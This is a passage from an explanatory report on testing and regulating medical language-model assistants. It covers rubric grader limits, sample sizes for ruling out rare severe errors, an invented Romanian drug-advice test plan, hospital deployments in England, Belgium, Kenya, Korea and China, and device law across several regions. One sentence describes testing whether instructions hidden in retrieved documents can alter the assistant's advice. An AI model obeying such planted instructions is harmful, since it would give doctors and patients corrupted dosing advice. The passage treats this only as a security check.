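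Even a perfect grader checks only what is in the rubric. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They took answers that OpenAI's o3 had written to questions from three medical benchmarks, had another model insert one error into each, and scored both versions. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, read a sample of the pairs and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

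Both versions most often received the same score. On HealthBench, the original beat the altered version 60% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made no noticeable difference. The rubrics caught failures that their writers had expected, such as telling a patient with an emergency to wait. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors they caught least often, because nobody can list every wrong number in advance.

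Farrow and colleagues also checked each statement in an answer against web search results. On 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally, the check flagged about 78% of the inserted errors. But it also flagged something in 55.3% of the original answers, and the team did not establish how many of those were real mistakes. A hospital might get fewer false alarms by checking doses against its own drug list, which is much smaller and more reliable than the web.

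Automated graders are also poor at noticing what is missing. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) found that graders scored between 0.49 and 0.66 at identifying incomplete medical answers, where 0.5 is chance. Even with the graders' help, clinicians would have had to read more than 90% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. When a grader and a clinician both judged an answer incomplete, they named the same main omission only a quarter of the time. A hospital therefore needs qualified people to read the whole answer to check for severe errors.

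### How many cases it takes to rule out rare harm

If the readers find no severe error, how strongly this suggests that severe errors are rare depends on the number of cases. If the true rate of severe errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

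If a tool makes no severe errors in 300 test cases, the upper limit on its severe error rate is about 1%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, a hospital needs 3,000 cases without a severe error. If doctors ask the tool 50,000 questions a year, a 1% rate means 500 severe errors a year and a 0.1% rate means 50, or about one a week. Most of the studies described so far are far too small to rule out either rate for the answers a doctor would receive.

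The cases also have to be independent. Ten rewordings of each of 30 cases give 300 answers, but a model that misunderstands one wording of a case will probably misunderstand others. If the correlation between rewordings is 0.5, the 300 answers carry about as much information as 55 independent ones (300/(1 + 9 × 0.5)), which makes the upper limit about 5%.

Missed errors weaken the result too. If the readers notice only half of the severe errors, finding none in 3,000 cases supports an upper limit of 0.2% on the severe error rate. And if one patient in ten speaks a minority language, 3,000 representative cases include only 300 from that group, so the limit for that group is still 1%.

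### An invented example: a drug-advice assistant

The hospital, assistant and figures in this example are invented. A Romanian hospital wants to give its doctors an assistant that answers questions in Romanian about drug doses, drug interactions and dose adjustments for patients with poor kidney function. The assistant retrieves passages from the national drug information and the hospital's protocols, and shows them with each answer. It also drafts take-home instructions for patients in both Romanian and Hungarian, because a fifth of the patients speak mainly Hungarian.

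The hospital first writes down the intended use, which is advice to doctors about adult inpatients. It excludes children, pregnancy, chemotherapy and direct use by patients. It then lists what it wants to show, how it will test each claim and which results will stop the project.

| Claim | Test | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Doses match the current drug list | 500 questions answered in the list, many about patients with weak kidneys | More than 2% are wrong |
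| Severe errors occur in fewer than 0.1% of answers | 3,000 separate questions from the pharmacy's past enquiries, with two pharmacists reading every answer | There is any severe error |
| The assistant uses the valid source when passages conflict | 200 questions, each with a current passage and an outdated or foreign one | More than 1% of answers follow the wrong passage |
| It adopts new rules | 100 rules that changed in the past year, tested before and after staff replace the document | Any answer still follows the old rule |
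| It corrects false statements | 200 pairs of questions, one with a true statement and one with a false one | It accepts any dangerous statement |
| Hungarian instructions are safe | 600 sets of instructions, read by Hungarian-speaking pharmacists | There is any severe error |
| It works in the live system | Six weeks of silent running on questions to the pharmacist on call | There is any severe error, or more than 5% of answers arrive too late |

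Before the tests begin, the pharmacists define a severe error as one that could cause death, lasting injury or a longer hospital stay if a doctor followed the advice. They also agree that a third pharmacist will decide when two disagree. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), which tested medical answers in the West African language Hausa, shows why they need to do this first. Its raters agreed poorly on which answers were harmful, and the researchers wrote their rule for settling disputes only after seeing the disagreement.

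To test how the model handles conflicting sources, the hospital varies the order of the two passages and sometimes removes the date from one. In some cases both documents are valid but disagree, for instance when the hospital's protocol sets a lower maximum dose than the national information, and the model should report the disagreement. This test matters because Bergamaschi and colleagues found that models readily follow a wrong edition of a guideline when given one.

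The test of new rules checks for the opposite fault, where an answer stays the same after staff replace the document. If that happens, the assistant is probably relying on what it learned in training. The hospital also includes questions about rules that have not changed, to check whether the new document changes answers that were already correct.

In one test question, a doctor falsely states that an adult can take 6 grams of paracetamol a day and asks how to divide the doses. The usual maximum is 4 grams, and the assistant should correct the error before discussing timing. A paired question gives the correct maximum, so that an assistant can't pass by objecting to everything.

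The Hungarian test needs questions and notes written by Hungarian speakers, including the mix of Hungarian and Romanian that patients use. Translations would be easier to get but would miss much of this. If 600 sets of instructions are tested and all are flawless, the upper limit on the rate of severe errors in Hungarian is 0.5%, five times the limit for the doctors' questions. The hospital could test 3,000 sets or have a bilingual pharmacist approve every one.

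The hospital also has to test the exact model it will use. In the Hausa study, a top model followed the guidelines even when asked leading questions, and the researchers found the problem in the smaller models that poorer clinics can run. These are often compressed to fit cheap hardware, and a developer may have tested only the full version. The study had just 128 answers, but testing the exact model takes little extra work. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a similar gap in an assistant for nurses and midwives in Swahili-speaking Zanzibar. Its developers had tested it only in English, and they list a Swahili test and a review by clinicians among the conditions for using it in the field.

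Accuracy tests do not cover privacy or security. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 studies and found that two had assessed privacy and none had assessed security. The Romanian hospital therefore also checks whether one user can obtain details from another patient's record and whether instructions hidden in a retrieved document can change the assistant's advice, and it would stop the project if either were possible.

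Stopping at the first severe error is strict. An assistant with a true severe-error rate of 0.02%, one-fifth of the hospital's limit, would still have a 45% chance of making at least one severe error in 3,000 cases. The hospital could instead test 6,300 cases and allow up to two severe errors, which supports the same upper limit of 0.1%. The same assistant would then pass about 87% of the time, but the pharmacists would have to read more than twice as many answers.

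The hospital has to choose between these plans before it sees any results. If it started with 3,000 cases, found one error and then extended the test, the assistant would get a second chance to pass, which the calculation doesn't allow for. After a failure, the builder has to find and repair the cause, and the hospital has to test the new version on new questions. A repaired model may pass the old questions only because the builder fixed those particular answers.

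## What has happened when hospitals used these models?

A model can do well on tests and still perform poorly in a hospital, where records have gaps and doctors may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Most published results from real records and live care are for general models given local instructions or documents. There are few results for models trained on one country's medicine, and most of those are about paperwork.

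### Medication reviews on NHS records

England's National Health Service lets researchers study local practice without a language barrier. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-OSS-120B the coded records of patients in Cheshire and Merseyside and asked it to find unsafe prescribing and propose a specific remedy. The team chose 300 patients, from simple cases to people with many diseases and medicines, and excluded 23 because of data problems. An experienced clinician judged the model's reviews of the other 277. The study did not involve live care.

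The clinician found a problem that needed action in 206 of the 277 patients, and the model flagged all of them. It also raised false alarms for 12 of the 71 patients who had no such problem. The model identified every issue correctly in only 121 of the 206 patients and proposed a fully appropriate remedy in 71 of those 121, so about a third of the patients with a problem received a fully correct review. Including the 59 patients whom the model rightly left alone, its review was fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients, or 46.9%.

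The team sorted 178 failures by cause.

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on uncertain information | 51 | Advising a patient to stop methotrexate without consulting a specialist |
| Applying a guideline without regard to the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart medicines in a frail woman of 80 |
| Misunderstanding how care works in the UK | 30 | Treating two strengths of one drug as a mistaken duplicate |
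| Wrong facts | 25 | Describing a brand of angina drug as an opioid |
| Unsafe order of steps | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive before arranging another |

Thirty of these failures occurred because the model lacked information about UK practice. In another 11, classed as factual errors, the model applied thresholds that contradicted UK guidelines. These 41 failures were 23% of the total, so even complete information about the British system would not have prevented most of the failures. Avoiding the others required judgement about a particular patient, which a doctor needs in any country.

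A model can also fail to apply local knowledge it has been given. One woman took a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet of ramipril because no single tablet contains her daily dose of 3.75 mg. The model recommended that her doctor stop the smaller one, even though its instructions had explained that doctors often combine tablets in this way.

Some of the failures probably came from the set-up. The model had instructions to act decisively and not to treat a referral alone as a remedy, which may have encouraged overconfidence. The records contained no free-text notes, where a doctor might have explained why a frail patient had stopped her heart medicines. The model also could not look anything up or ask for more information.

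The perfect detection rate probably overstates the model's performance. The only reviewer saw the model's answers while judging each case and may have been swayed by them. When the team ran the model ten times on each patient, it flagged 96.4% of the initially flagged patients again. At that rate, a second run would miss about seven of the 206. The model was less consistent about patients it had not flagged at first, leaving only 62.9% of them unflagged again.

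A clinician also estimated what would happen if doctors carried out the faulty recommendations without checking them. About 92% of the failures would cause no harm or mild harm, and 7.5% would cause moderate harm. One failure, an instruction to stop a heart-rhythm drug immediately, could have caused severe harm. Reviews of long-term medicines leave time to correct a mistake, so these proportions may not apply to emergency care.

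Medical training helped only a little. On an automated scale from 0 to 1, MedGemma-27B scored 0.239 and the general Gemma model of the same size scored 0.196, while GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller general model, scored 0.334. The answer key came from the clinician's comments on GPT-OSS-120B's reviews, so it may have favoured models from that family.

### An assistant on a Brussels hospital's own servers

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, has put a general model into everyday use. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes the assistant, which opens inside the patient record software and runs Qwen3-235B on the hospital's own server. The server cost $400,000 and also serves other projects. The system gives the model the patient's recent documents, including letters and scan reports from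 other care providers in Brussels. It can also search medical articles and the hospital's procedures, most of them in French. Each answer lists its sources, which the doctor can open.

In a one-month pilot, 28 senior physicians from nine specialties held 482 conversations with the assistant. Eighteen used it daily and five gave up after trying it. The hospital then opened it to all physicians, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations, and just over half of these people used it at least once a week. Users mostly looked up specific information (36.8% of conversations), summarised records (26.5%) or drafted notes (20.7%). They asked for help with clinical decisions in another 11.0%, or 1,643 conversations.

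This is good evidence that a hospital can run such a system and that staff will keep using it. The hospital chose not to measure patient outcomes or time saved, so the pilot can't establish whether patients benefited. It also tested the assistant only with senior physicians, who are better placed than students to notice a wrong answer.

Physicians in the pilot rated 47 of 815 replies, or 5.8%, and 22 of the ratings were negative. The most common complaint was missing information. In one case, the record system had not indexed pathology results correctly, so the model never received them. One physician reported that the assistant seemed to confuse preventive and therapeutic doses of blood thinners, and another received an answer in Spanish.

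Once the assistant was in routine use, the share of replies that users rated fell below 1%. Users gave 190 ratings in five months, 100 of them negative. If users reported one bad answer in a hundred, 200 bad answers would produce only two reports. The share of bad answers that users actually report is unknown, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of safety.

Blinded comparison gives a better estimate of quality. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* describes a test at a Dutch academic hospital in which eight clinicians assessed 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which version a model had written. The model's summaries were about as correct as the physicians' and more concise, but less complete. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. They rejected nine of the model's summaries,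 even though the two versions had the same average total score.

### Errors and outcomes in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence on patients comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship. Since 2024 the officers have had an assistant called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's general model GPT-4o.

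The first version gave advice when the clinician pressed a button, without access to Kenyan guidelines. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. They judged that 99% of the advice agreed with local guidelines, but 7.8% of the answers contained a potentially harmful recommendation. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result.

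Some of the mistakes were specific to the local setting. The model read "FGC" in a clinician's notes as "female genital circumcision" when it meant "fair general condition". It flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although lower readings are normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. It also suggested tests that the clinics could not perform and drugs that were not on local lists. In a parallel study, clinicians said such answers made them trust the tool less, which may explain why they ignored much of its good advice.

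Clinicians followed 58% of the harmful recommendations at least in part, but only 22% of the beneficial ones. The difference may reflect how much the advice required clinicians to change, rather than a strong tendency to accept bad advice. In many of the most serious cases, the model's recommendation supported a mistake the clinician had already written down, so the clinician could "follow" it by doing nothing. Beneficial advice usually required a change of plan. The tool still does harm if it reassures clinicians about errors it was meant to catch.

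Penda rebuilt the assistant in January 2025. It now checks the notes automatically at several points in each visit, and its instructions include a summary of clinical guidelines and information about the clinics. A green signal means no concern, a yellow signal is optional to read, and a red signal blocks the next step until the clinician acknowledges it. In early tests, the tool issued so many red alerts about missing details in the patient's history that the developers made the alert threshold more lenient.

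*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without this version over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who read a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. That is one fewer diagnostic error for about every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. All but one of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, and the other worked for Nairobi County. The physicians' ratings depended on written notes, which the tool prompts clinicians to complete, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care.

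A randomised trial then tested whether patients recovered better when clinical officers had the assistant (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and 52 clinical officers had the assistant while 51 did not. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or having a missed diagnosis or inappropriate prescription. Experts judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

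Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the assistant and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial found no clear benefit. It was large enough to detect a halving of failures but not a modest improvement. Reliable results on hospital admissions and deaths could require more than 100,000 patients. The reviewers linked no serious adverse event to the assistant.

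As in the earlier study, clinicians with the assistant wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. These improvements may have been too small to affect recovery, or clinicians may have followed too little of the advice. Experts rated about 92% of 1,000 red-alert responses as safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of them. The experts considered the clinician's decision to follow or depart from the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases.

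The assistant cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. A health system might reasonably adopt it for better notes and lower costs. But a hospital that wants to claim the assistant improves patients' health would need to measure their health, because the reduction in recorded errors here did not produce a detectable difference in it.

### Results and announcements from East Asia

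Severance Hospital in Seoul is one of the few hospitals to have published results for a model trained for its own language and records. *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team started from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that a Korean company had trained further on Korean text. They continued its pretraining on Korean and English medical text, because Korean doctors mix the two languages in their notes. They then fine-tuned it on 300 examples each of emergency discharge summaries and pre-anaesthesia assessments. The hospital has used the model in routine care since November 2024. The project cost less than $1.5 million.

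Before launch, two physicians rated 100 drafts of each type of document. The discharge summaries scored 4.73 out of 5 for safety and 3.32 out of 4 for being usable without changes. The anaesthesia assessments scored lower, at 3.88 and 2.58. In 33 of 200 ratings (16.5%), the physicians judged that an anaesthesia draft would negatively affect medical decisions. The developers had already left out the sections that require an anaesthetist's judgement, so evidently a summary of existing facts can also mislead.

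Before this fine-tuning, the underlying medical model correctly answered only 47% of questions from the Korean doctors' licensing examination. It would be a poor source of advice, but drafting a discharge summary mainly requires finding and condensing what is in the record. The ratings do not show that local training was necessary, because the hospital did not test a general model on the same drafts.

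The strongest trial from China used a general model. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), Tao, Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to use a chatbot called PreA alone, use it with staff help, or not use it before seeing a specialist. PreA, built on a small OpenAI model, asked about symptoms and wrote a report for the doctor. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.41 for those who did not use it, a reduction of 28.7%. Patients who used it also found it easier to communicate with their doctor.

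The trial did not test whether PreA made diagnoses more accurate or patients healthier. Only doctors saved time, because patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot. Doctors rated PreA's reports much higher than the control reports, but the control reports gave only the patient's age and sex, so almost any medical history would have been more useful.

Before the trial, the team had also fine-tuned the chatbot on 515 recorded consultations from Chinese clinics. In simulated consultations, the quality of its diagnoses fell from 4.67 to 2.47 out of 5. The tuned version had learned hurried doctors' habits, including speaking brusquely and skipping questions, and gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases. A larger or better-chosen set of conversations might have helped. Builders who tune a model on local records risk teaching it what doctors had time to do rather than good local medicine.

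Most other reports from East Asian hospitals are announcements. West China Hospital estimated in China Daily that its documentation tool saved doctors more than 300,000 hours in 2025, which works out at about 16 minutes for each of its 1.1 million records. At East Hospital in Shanghai, some doctors hesitated to use Med-Go because answers could take 20 to 40 seconds. Adoption also varied with the attitude of department heads.

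*대형병원, AI 통합 플랫폼 경쟁* (ETNews, 2026) reports that a consortium of 21 institutions in South Korea agreed in September on a standard way to connect AI systems to hospital records and has begun to develop trial versions of AI agents for hospital work. For Japan, Agweyu and colleagues cite a pilot trial in which a language model helped staff write better notes without loss of accuracy. That result concerns documentation, and there is not yet comparable evidence from patient care for the large Japanese models.

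### What can go wrong after launch

An assistant can become less safe even if nobody changes the model. Guidelines are updated, so every document in the collection needs a named person who watches for a new edition. Drug lists change more often, as new brands appear and others run short. The model in the NHS study gave three different false descriptions of Monomil XL, a brand of a common angina drug. A hospital that starts stocking a new brand should therefore test the assistant on the brand name, even when the active substance is old.

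The supply of patient data can also fail without warning, as it did with the pathology results in Brussels. Doctors may not notice, because the assistant still writes a fluent summary from whatever data it receives.

Replacing the base model is a larger change because it can alter answers on every subject. In Brussels, Griot and colleagues first test a new model on MedQA, a collection of medical examination questions, and on the hospital's own tasks. Selected physicians then use it for a fixed period before the hospital releases it to everyone or rejects it. A version record links each answer to the model that produced it. MedQA does not come from Belgian examinations, so the hospital has to rely on its own tasks to catch local errors. If the hospital uses a model through an online service, the provider can change the model without these checks unless the contract lets the hospital keep a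 fixed version.

Overreliance is harder to measure, because a doctor who accepts nearly all of the assistant's advice may be getting good advice. The hospital has to measure separately how often doctors accept advice that reviewers later judge wrong. If doctors accept 90% of the correct answers and 85% of the wrong ones, they are hardly checking the advice. Low acceptance of correct answers, as with the red alerts in Kenya, is a different problem. Clearer or less frequent alerts may help with it.

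### A cycle of retesting

The invented Romanian hospital from the previous section could organise these checks as follows. Its doctors ask the drug-advice assistant about 1,000 questions a week.

| When | What the hospital does | What makes it act |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Asks about invented patients whose records contain known facts | Pauses the assistant if any data source is missing |
| Every week | Two pharmacists read 60 randomly chosen answers and every reported error | Pauses the affected use after a severe error |
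| When a guideline or drug list changes | Replaces the document, then asks about the new rule and related rules that stayed the same | Blocks the topic until all the answers are right |
| Every three months | Compares how often doctors accept correct and wrong advice, and what they use the assistant for | Retrains staff or changes the display |
| Before a new model, prompt or search program | Repeats the full tests on the old and new versions, then runs the new one silently and with a small group of doctors | Keeps the old version if the new one makes a severe error |
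| Every year | Replaces old test questions and reviews the intended use | Withdraws any use that no longer meets its limits |

The weekly sample would quickly reveal a sudden, large decline. If a faulty update made 2% of answers seriously wrong, that week's 60 random answers would have a 70% chance of including at least one of them, rising to 91% after two weeks. If only 0.1% of answers were seriously wrong, the problem would usually go unnoticed for much longer, with a 21% chance of seeing at least one such error in the first four weeks. The hospital therefore also needs reports from staff, and should review extra answers about high-risk drugs. It has to leave these out when it estimates the overall error rate from the random sample.

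The hospital should compare the two models' individual answers as well as their total scores. Suppose the old model answers 475 of 500 questions correctly and the new one 480. The new model may have fixed 20 of the old one's mistakes and made 15 new ones, and the pharmacists need to read those 15 before they approve it. They should also ask both models each question several times, because a difference in a single run may be chance. In the NHS study, only 14% of patients received highly consistent reviews over ten runs.

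After a severe error, the hospital has to find other patients who may have received the same advice. Suppose an outdated dosing table stayed in the collection for three weeks after a revision. If the hospital has logged the model version and the retrieved passages for every answer, a pharmacist can list all the answers that used the table in those weeks and contact the doctors who asked for them.

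## What do regulators require, and who answers for errors?

The hypothetical Romanian hospital must find out whether its drug-advice assistant is legally a medical device before letting doctors use it. If it is, the law sets out what the maker must prove and may require an outside body to check the evidence. Otherwise, the hospital can largely choose its own tests, subject to privacy law and the ordinary duty of care to patients.

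### When a language model becomes a medical device

Regulatory requirements depend mainly on the model's intended purpose. Under *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The maker's instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation establish that purpose.

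Suppose a hospital builds two tools on the same language model. The first turns a recorded consultation into a note, which the doctor corrects and signs. It usually falls outside the device rules because it mainly stores and condenses information the doctor already has. The second is a device because it reads a patient's kidney results and recommends halving a dose. In the Snitem case of 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a program that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses is a device, even though it does not act directly on the body. The Romanian assistant is almost certainly a device too, because it adjusts doses for patients with weak kidneys. If it only displayed passages from the drug list, it would resemble a reference book.

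The EU sorts medical devices into four classes by risk. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in the second-lowest class or higher. It moves up a class if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient, and into the highest if it could cause death or irreversible damage. A notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state, must assess products in these three classes before sale.

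A note summariser can become a regulated medical device if it starts to list possible diagnoses or rank patients by urgency. Singapore General Hospital's *AI in healthcare* points out that regulators designed their approach for tools with a specific clinical output, whereas one generative model can both summarise records and suggest diagnoses. Users may also use a tool for something its maker didn't intend, for example by asking a note summariser what to prescribe.

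Builders can remain subject to lighter regulation by limiting a model's stated purpose, as the University of Tokyo does by restricting its models to office work. But a model's legal category is an imperfect guide to its danger, because even a summary of existing facts can mislead, as some of the anaesthesia drafts in Seoul did.

### What the European Union requires

A maker must show that its device is safe and works for the intended patients, but the EU's device regulation does not require evidence from each country where the product is sold. Once a product has a CE mark, which signals that it meets EU requirements, the maker can sell it in every member state. A state can require instructions in its own language, but a manual in Romanian does not show that the model's medical answers are correct in Romanian. An assessor may well ask about this, but the regulation does not mention a model's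 accuracy in a particular language or national clinical guidelines.

Article 10 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the data used to train and test a high-risk system to reflect the geographical and contextual setting in which people will use it, as far as the intended purpose makes this necessary. Makers also have to document where the data came from and how they prepared it. A Romanian hospital could reasonably argue that "setting" includes its language and guidelines, although the article mentions neither.

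These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), most AI devices that need a notified body count as high-risk. Their makers were due to comply from August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date to 2 August 2028. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for emergency triage, must comply from 2 December 2027. The same regulation requires the European Commission to specify by August 2027 when makers can skip an AI Act requirement because the device rules already give equal protection.

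Change control is stricter for the model than for its documents. A maker must inform the notified body of substantial changes to a certified device, and under the AI Act a substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the maker described the change in the original one. A maker could plan and describe the switch to a new guideline edition in advance, but doing so for a new base model would be much harder.

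Under the 2026 regulation, a product already on the market before August 2028 can remain exempt from the new high-risk duties until its design changes significantly, at which point they all apply. A maker could therefore keep an outdated base model partly to avoid the paperwork for a better one.

The maker is primarily responsible for monitoring and has to collect experience from use and report serious incidents to the authorities. The AI Act will add duties for hospitals that use high-risk systems, including assigning competent people to oversee them, keeping logs for at least six months and telling the maker about risks.

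This arrangement may change again. In December 2025 the Commission proposed taking devices out of most of the AI Act and adding AI requirements to the device rules later. Lawmakers rejected that approach in the 2026 regulation, but the proposal is still under negotiation as part of a wider revision of the device rules. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) records that several governments support it and that the European Parliament aims to vote in early 2027. MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, also sees the revision as the way to resolve its remaining concerns about parallel rules. The German Medical Association (2026) wants legislators either to drop the change or to copy the AI Act's requirements, including hospitals' duties, into the device rules. A builder planning for 2028 can't yet know which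 law will contain its obligations.

### Models that a hospital makes for itself

A European hospital that makes its own device can be exempt from most of the medical device regulation. It needs no CE mark or notified body, but it must still meet the basic safety and performance requirements. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which brings together the national regulators, explains the other conditions in its *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023). The guidance's examples include software that a hospital develops and its staff use on site.

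The hospital has to manage quality and risks, document the design and performance, and correct faults that emerge in use. It must also publish a declaration that identifies the device and lists any safety requirement the device does not fully meet. Regulators can ask for the documents at any time, but nobody outside the hospital has to approve the device before staff use it on patients.

One condition that matters particularly for language models is that the hospital must justify that no equivalent CE-marked device on its national market meets its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance. The guidance's criteria for comparing devices include design, population, kind of user and critical aspects of performance, but it does not mention language or national guidelines. The Romanian hospital could still argue that a commercial product is not equivalent if it makes more dosing errors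 in Romanian. The natural way to prove this would be to test both on the same questions. Saving money is not a sufficient reason, and presumably neither is national independence. If an equivalent product appears later, the hospital should start moving to it.

The exemption also applies only within one legal entity. Several hospitals can share a device if they belong to the same organisation, and staff can use software remotely, but the hospital cannot pass the device to a separate institution. An app that patients use at home does not qualify. The regulation also excludes manufacture on an "industrial scale" but does not define the term. A European country could therefore rarely use this route for a national model unless one organisation ran all the hospitals.

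Under the AI Act's main rule, a device is high-risk only if it requires an outside assessment. Under this wording, an in-house device appears to be exempt from the Act's requirements for documented and representative data, unless it has a separately listed use such as emergency triage. A hospital that adapts an open model for its own doctors could then face fewer checks on training data than a company selling the same tool.

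Britain is less permissive. *General information on the Health Institution Exemption*, from the medicines and devices regulator (MHRA), explains that the current exemption covers laboratory tests on samples such as blood, but not general medical devices, including software.

### South Korea and Singapore

South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety (MFDS) was early to publish guidance specifically on generative AI, issuing it on 24 January 2025, the day the Digital Medical Products Act took effect. According to MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on generative AI-enabled medical devices* (2025), the guidance gives examples of such devices and explains how to complete an application. MFDS's *Guidance on the Review and Approval of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Medical Devices* (2023) already covered software that supports clinical decisions. Seoul National University Hospital's KMed.ai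 both summarises records and makes recommendations, so some of its functions could count as medical devices and others not.

The law gives makers some freedom over what evidence they submit. In an outline for other regulators, MFDS (2025) listed data from routine care and component tests among the acceptable evidence. Dailypharm reports that makers of device software can also omit or replace clinical trial data if they justify this and the ministry agrees. The ministry based its more detailed criteria on a review of about 1,000 authorised products, some of which it had approved on performance tests alone.

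These provisions concern the type of evidence and leave open whether a model tested in English, or on American patients, needs a further test in Korean, and whether its advice must match Korean guidelines. Accuracy in reading scans may carry over from one country to another, but a recommendation that depends on Korean insurance rules will not. The outline also requires security management throughout the product's life and provides for changes that a maker plans in advance. A builder could use the provision for planned changes to update its documents regularly, but a change of base model raises the same difficulty as in Europe.

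Singapore has gone furthest in easing the rules for public hospitals. Under an order that took effect on 13 February 2026, selected public healthcare entities can develop AI device software for use in public healthcare without registering the product or holding a manufacturer's licence. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *HSA introduces exemption from manufacturer’s licensing and product registration requirements for AI-SaMD* (2026) notes that the exemption comes with safeguards. When the government announced the plan in 2025, it intended to treat all public institutions as one system, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. That would let a public developer share a model with hospitals across the country. The European exemption would not allow this if the hospitals were separate legal entities.

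The Ministry of Health's updated AI in Healthcare Guidelines, AIHGle 2.0, followed in March 2026 and set out good practice for developers, healthcare institutions and professionals. In *Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How, Senior Minister of State*, Tan (2026) summarises the main expectations as safety and performance testing, multidisciplinary oversight, monitoring after launch, incident reporting and keeping professional judgement with people. Monitoring is therefore largely the hospital's responsibility.

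Tan's summary includes no separate requirement for each language or for agreement with Singapore's clinical guidelines. This matters because public hospitals already use Note Buddy, a tool that transcribes and summarises consultations in the country's four main languages. An overall accuracy figure could hide a weakness in Tamil. Tan also warns that checks have to change when a system acts by itself. A doctor can correct a drafted note before anyone acts on it, but if an agent books the wrong follow-up test, the hospital needs to be able to stop the system and reconstruct what it did.

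### Japan, China and Brazil

Japan's device law has covered medical software since 2014. Since 2020 it has allowed makers to have plans for later changes approved in advance, which suits AI products that improve with new data. A 2018 health ministry notice makes doctors responsible for the final decision when they use AI. These provisions were not written for models tuned to Japanese guidelines, and they do not specify how a maker should prove that a model's answers follow those guidelines. Developers of the large Japanese models have not had to resolve this question because they rule out use for diagnosis and treatment. A hospital that used one of these models to recommend drugs would be using it for a new purpose, and could not rely on the developers' tests on paperwork tasks.

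In China, a 2021 classification rule from the device regulator covers AI software whose core function is to process data from medical devices, such as scans, for a medical purpose. The rule excludes software that works on patients' descriptions of their symptoms or on the written conclusions of test reports. A text-based assistant that Europe would treat as a device may therefore need no device approval in China. For AI products that count as devices, review guidance from 2022 covers the sources of training data and the effect of later changes to the algorithm. Separate rules on online medicine, also from 2022, forbid AI from replacing the doctor in a consultation and from issuing prescriptions automatically.

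Much then depends on the hospital's own controls. Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Ethical and Safety Risks of Healthcare LLMs in China*, report that none of the institutions they examined had a comparable set of ethics and safety questions for testing a model before use. Ethics boards often treated AI projects as ordinary computer systems, and few hospitals sampled the answers after launch. The paper does not give the number of institutions or interviews, so it is weak evidence of how common these gaps are. It also describes 2024 National Health Commission guidelines on managing medical language models, but it cites a Korean diabetes guideline for them, so its account of the national rules should be treated with caution.

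Brazil's health regulator, Anvisa, has had rules for medical software since 2022. Makers that use AI must describe their training and validation data and explain the training history. Hospitals can develop lower-risk software for their own use without registering it if they validate it. Significant changes to the clinical function of a registered product need Anvisa's attention. Under these rules, the maker of a model like the one Abonizio and colleagues trained would have to disclose part of its provenance, but approval would not depend on whether the model agrees with the Ministry of Health's guidelines, even though those guidelines are binding in the public system.

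### Who answers for a wrong dose

Four parties can contribute to the same error, and each controls a different part of the system.

| Party | What it controls | A fault it would have to answer for |
|---|---|---|
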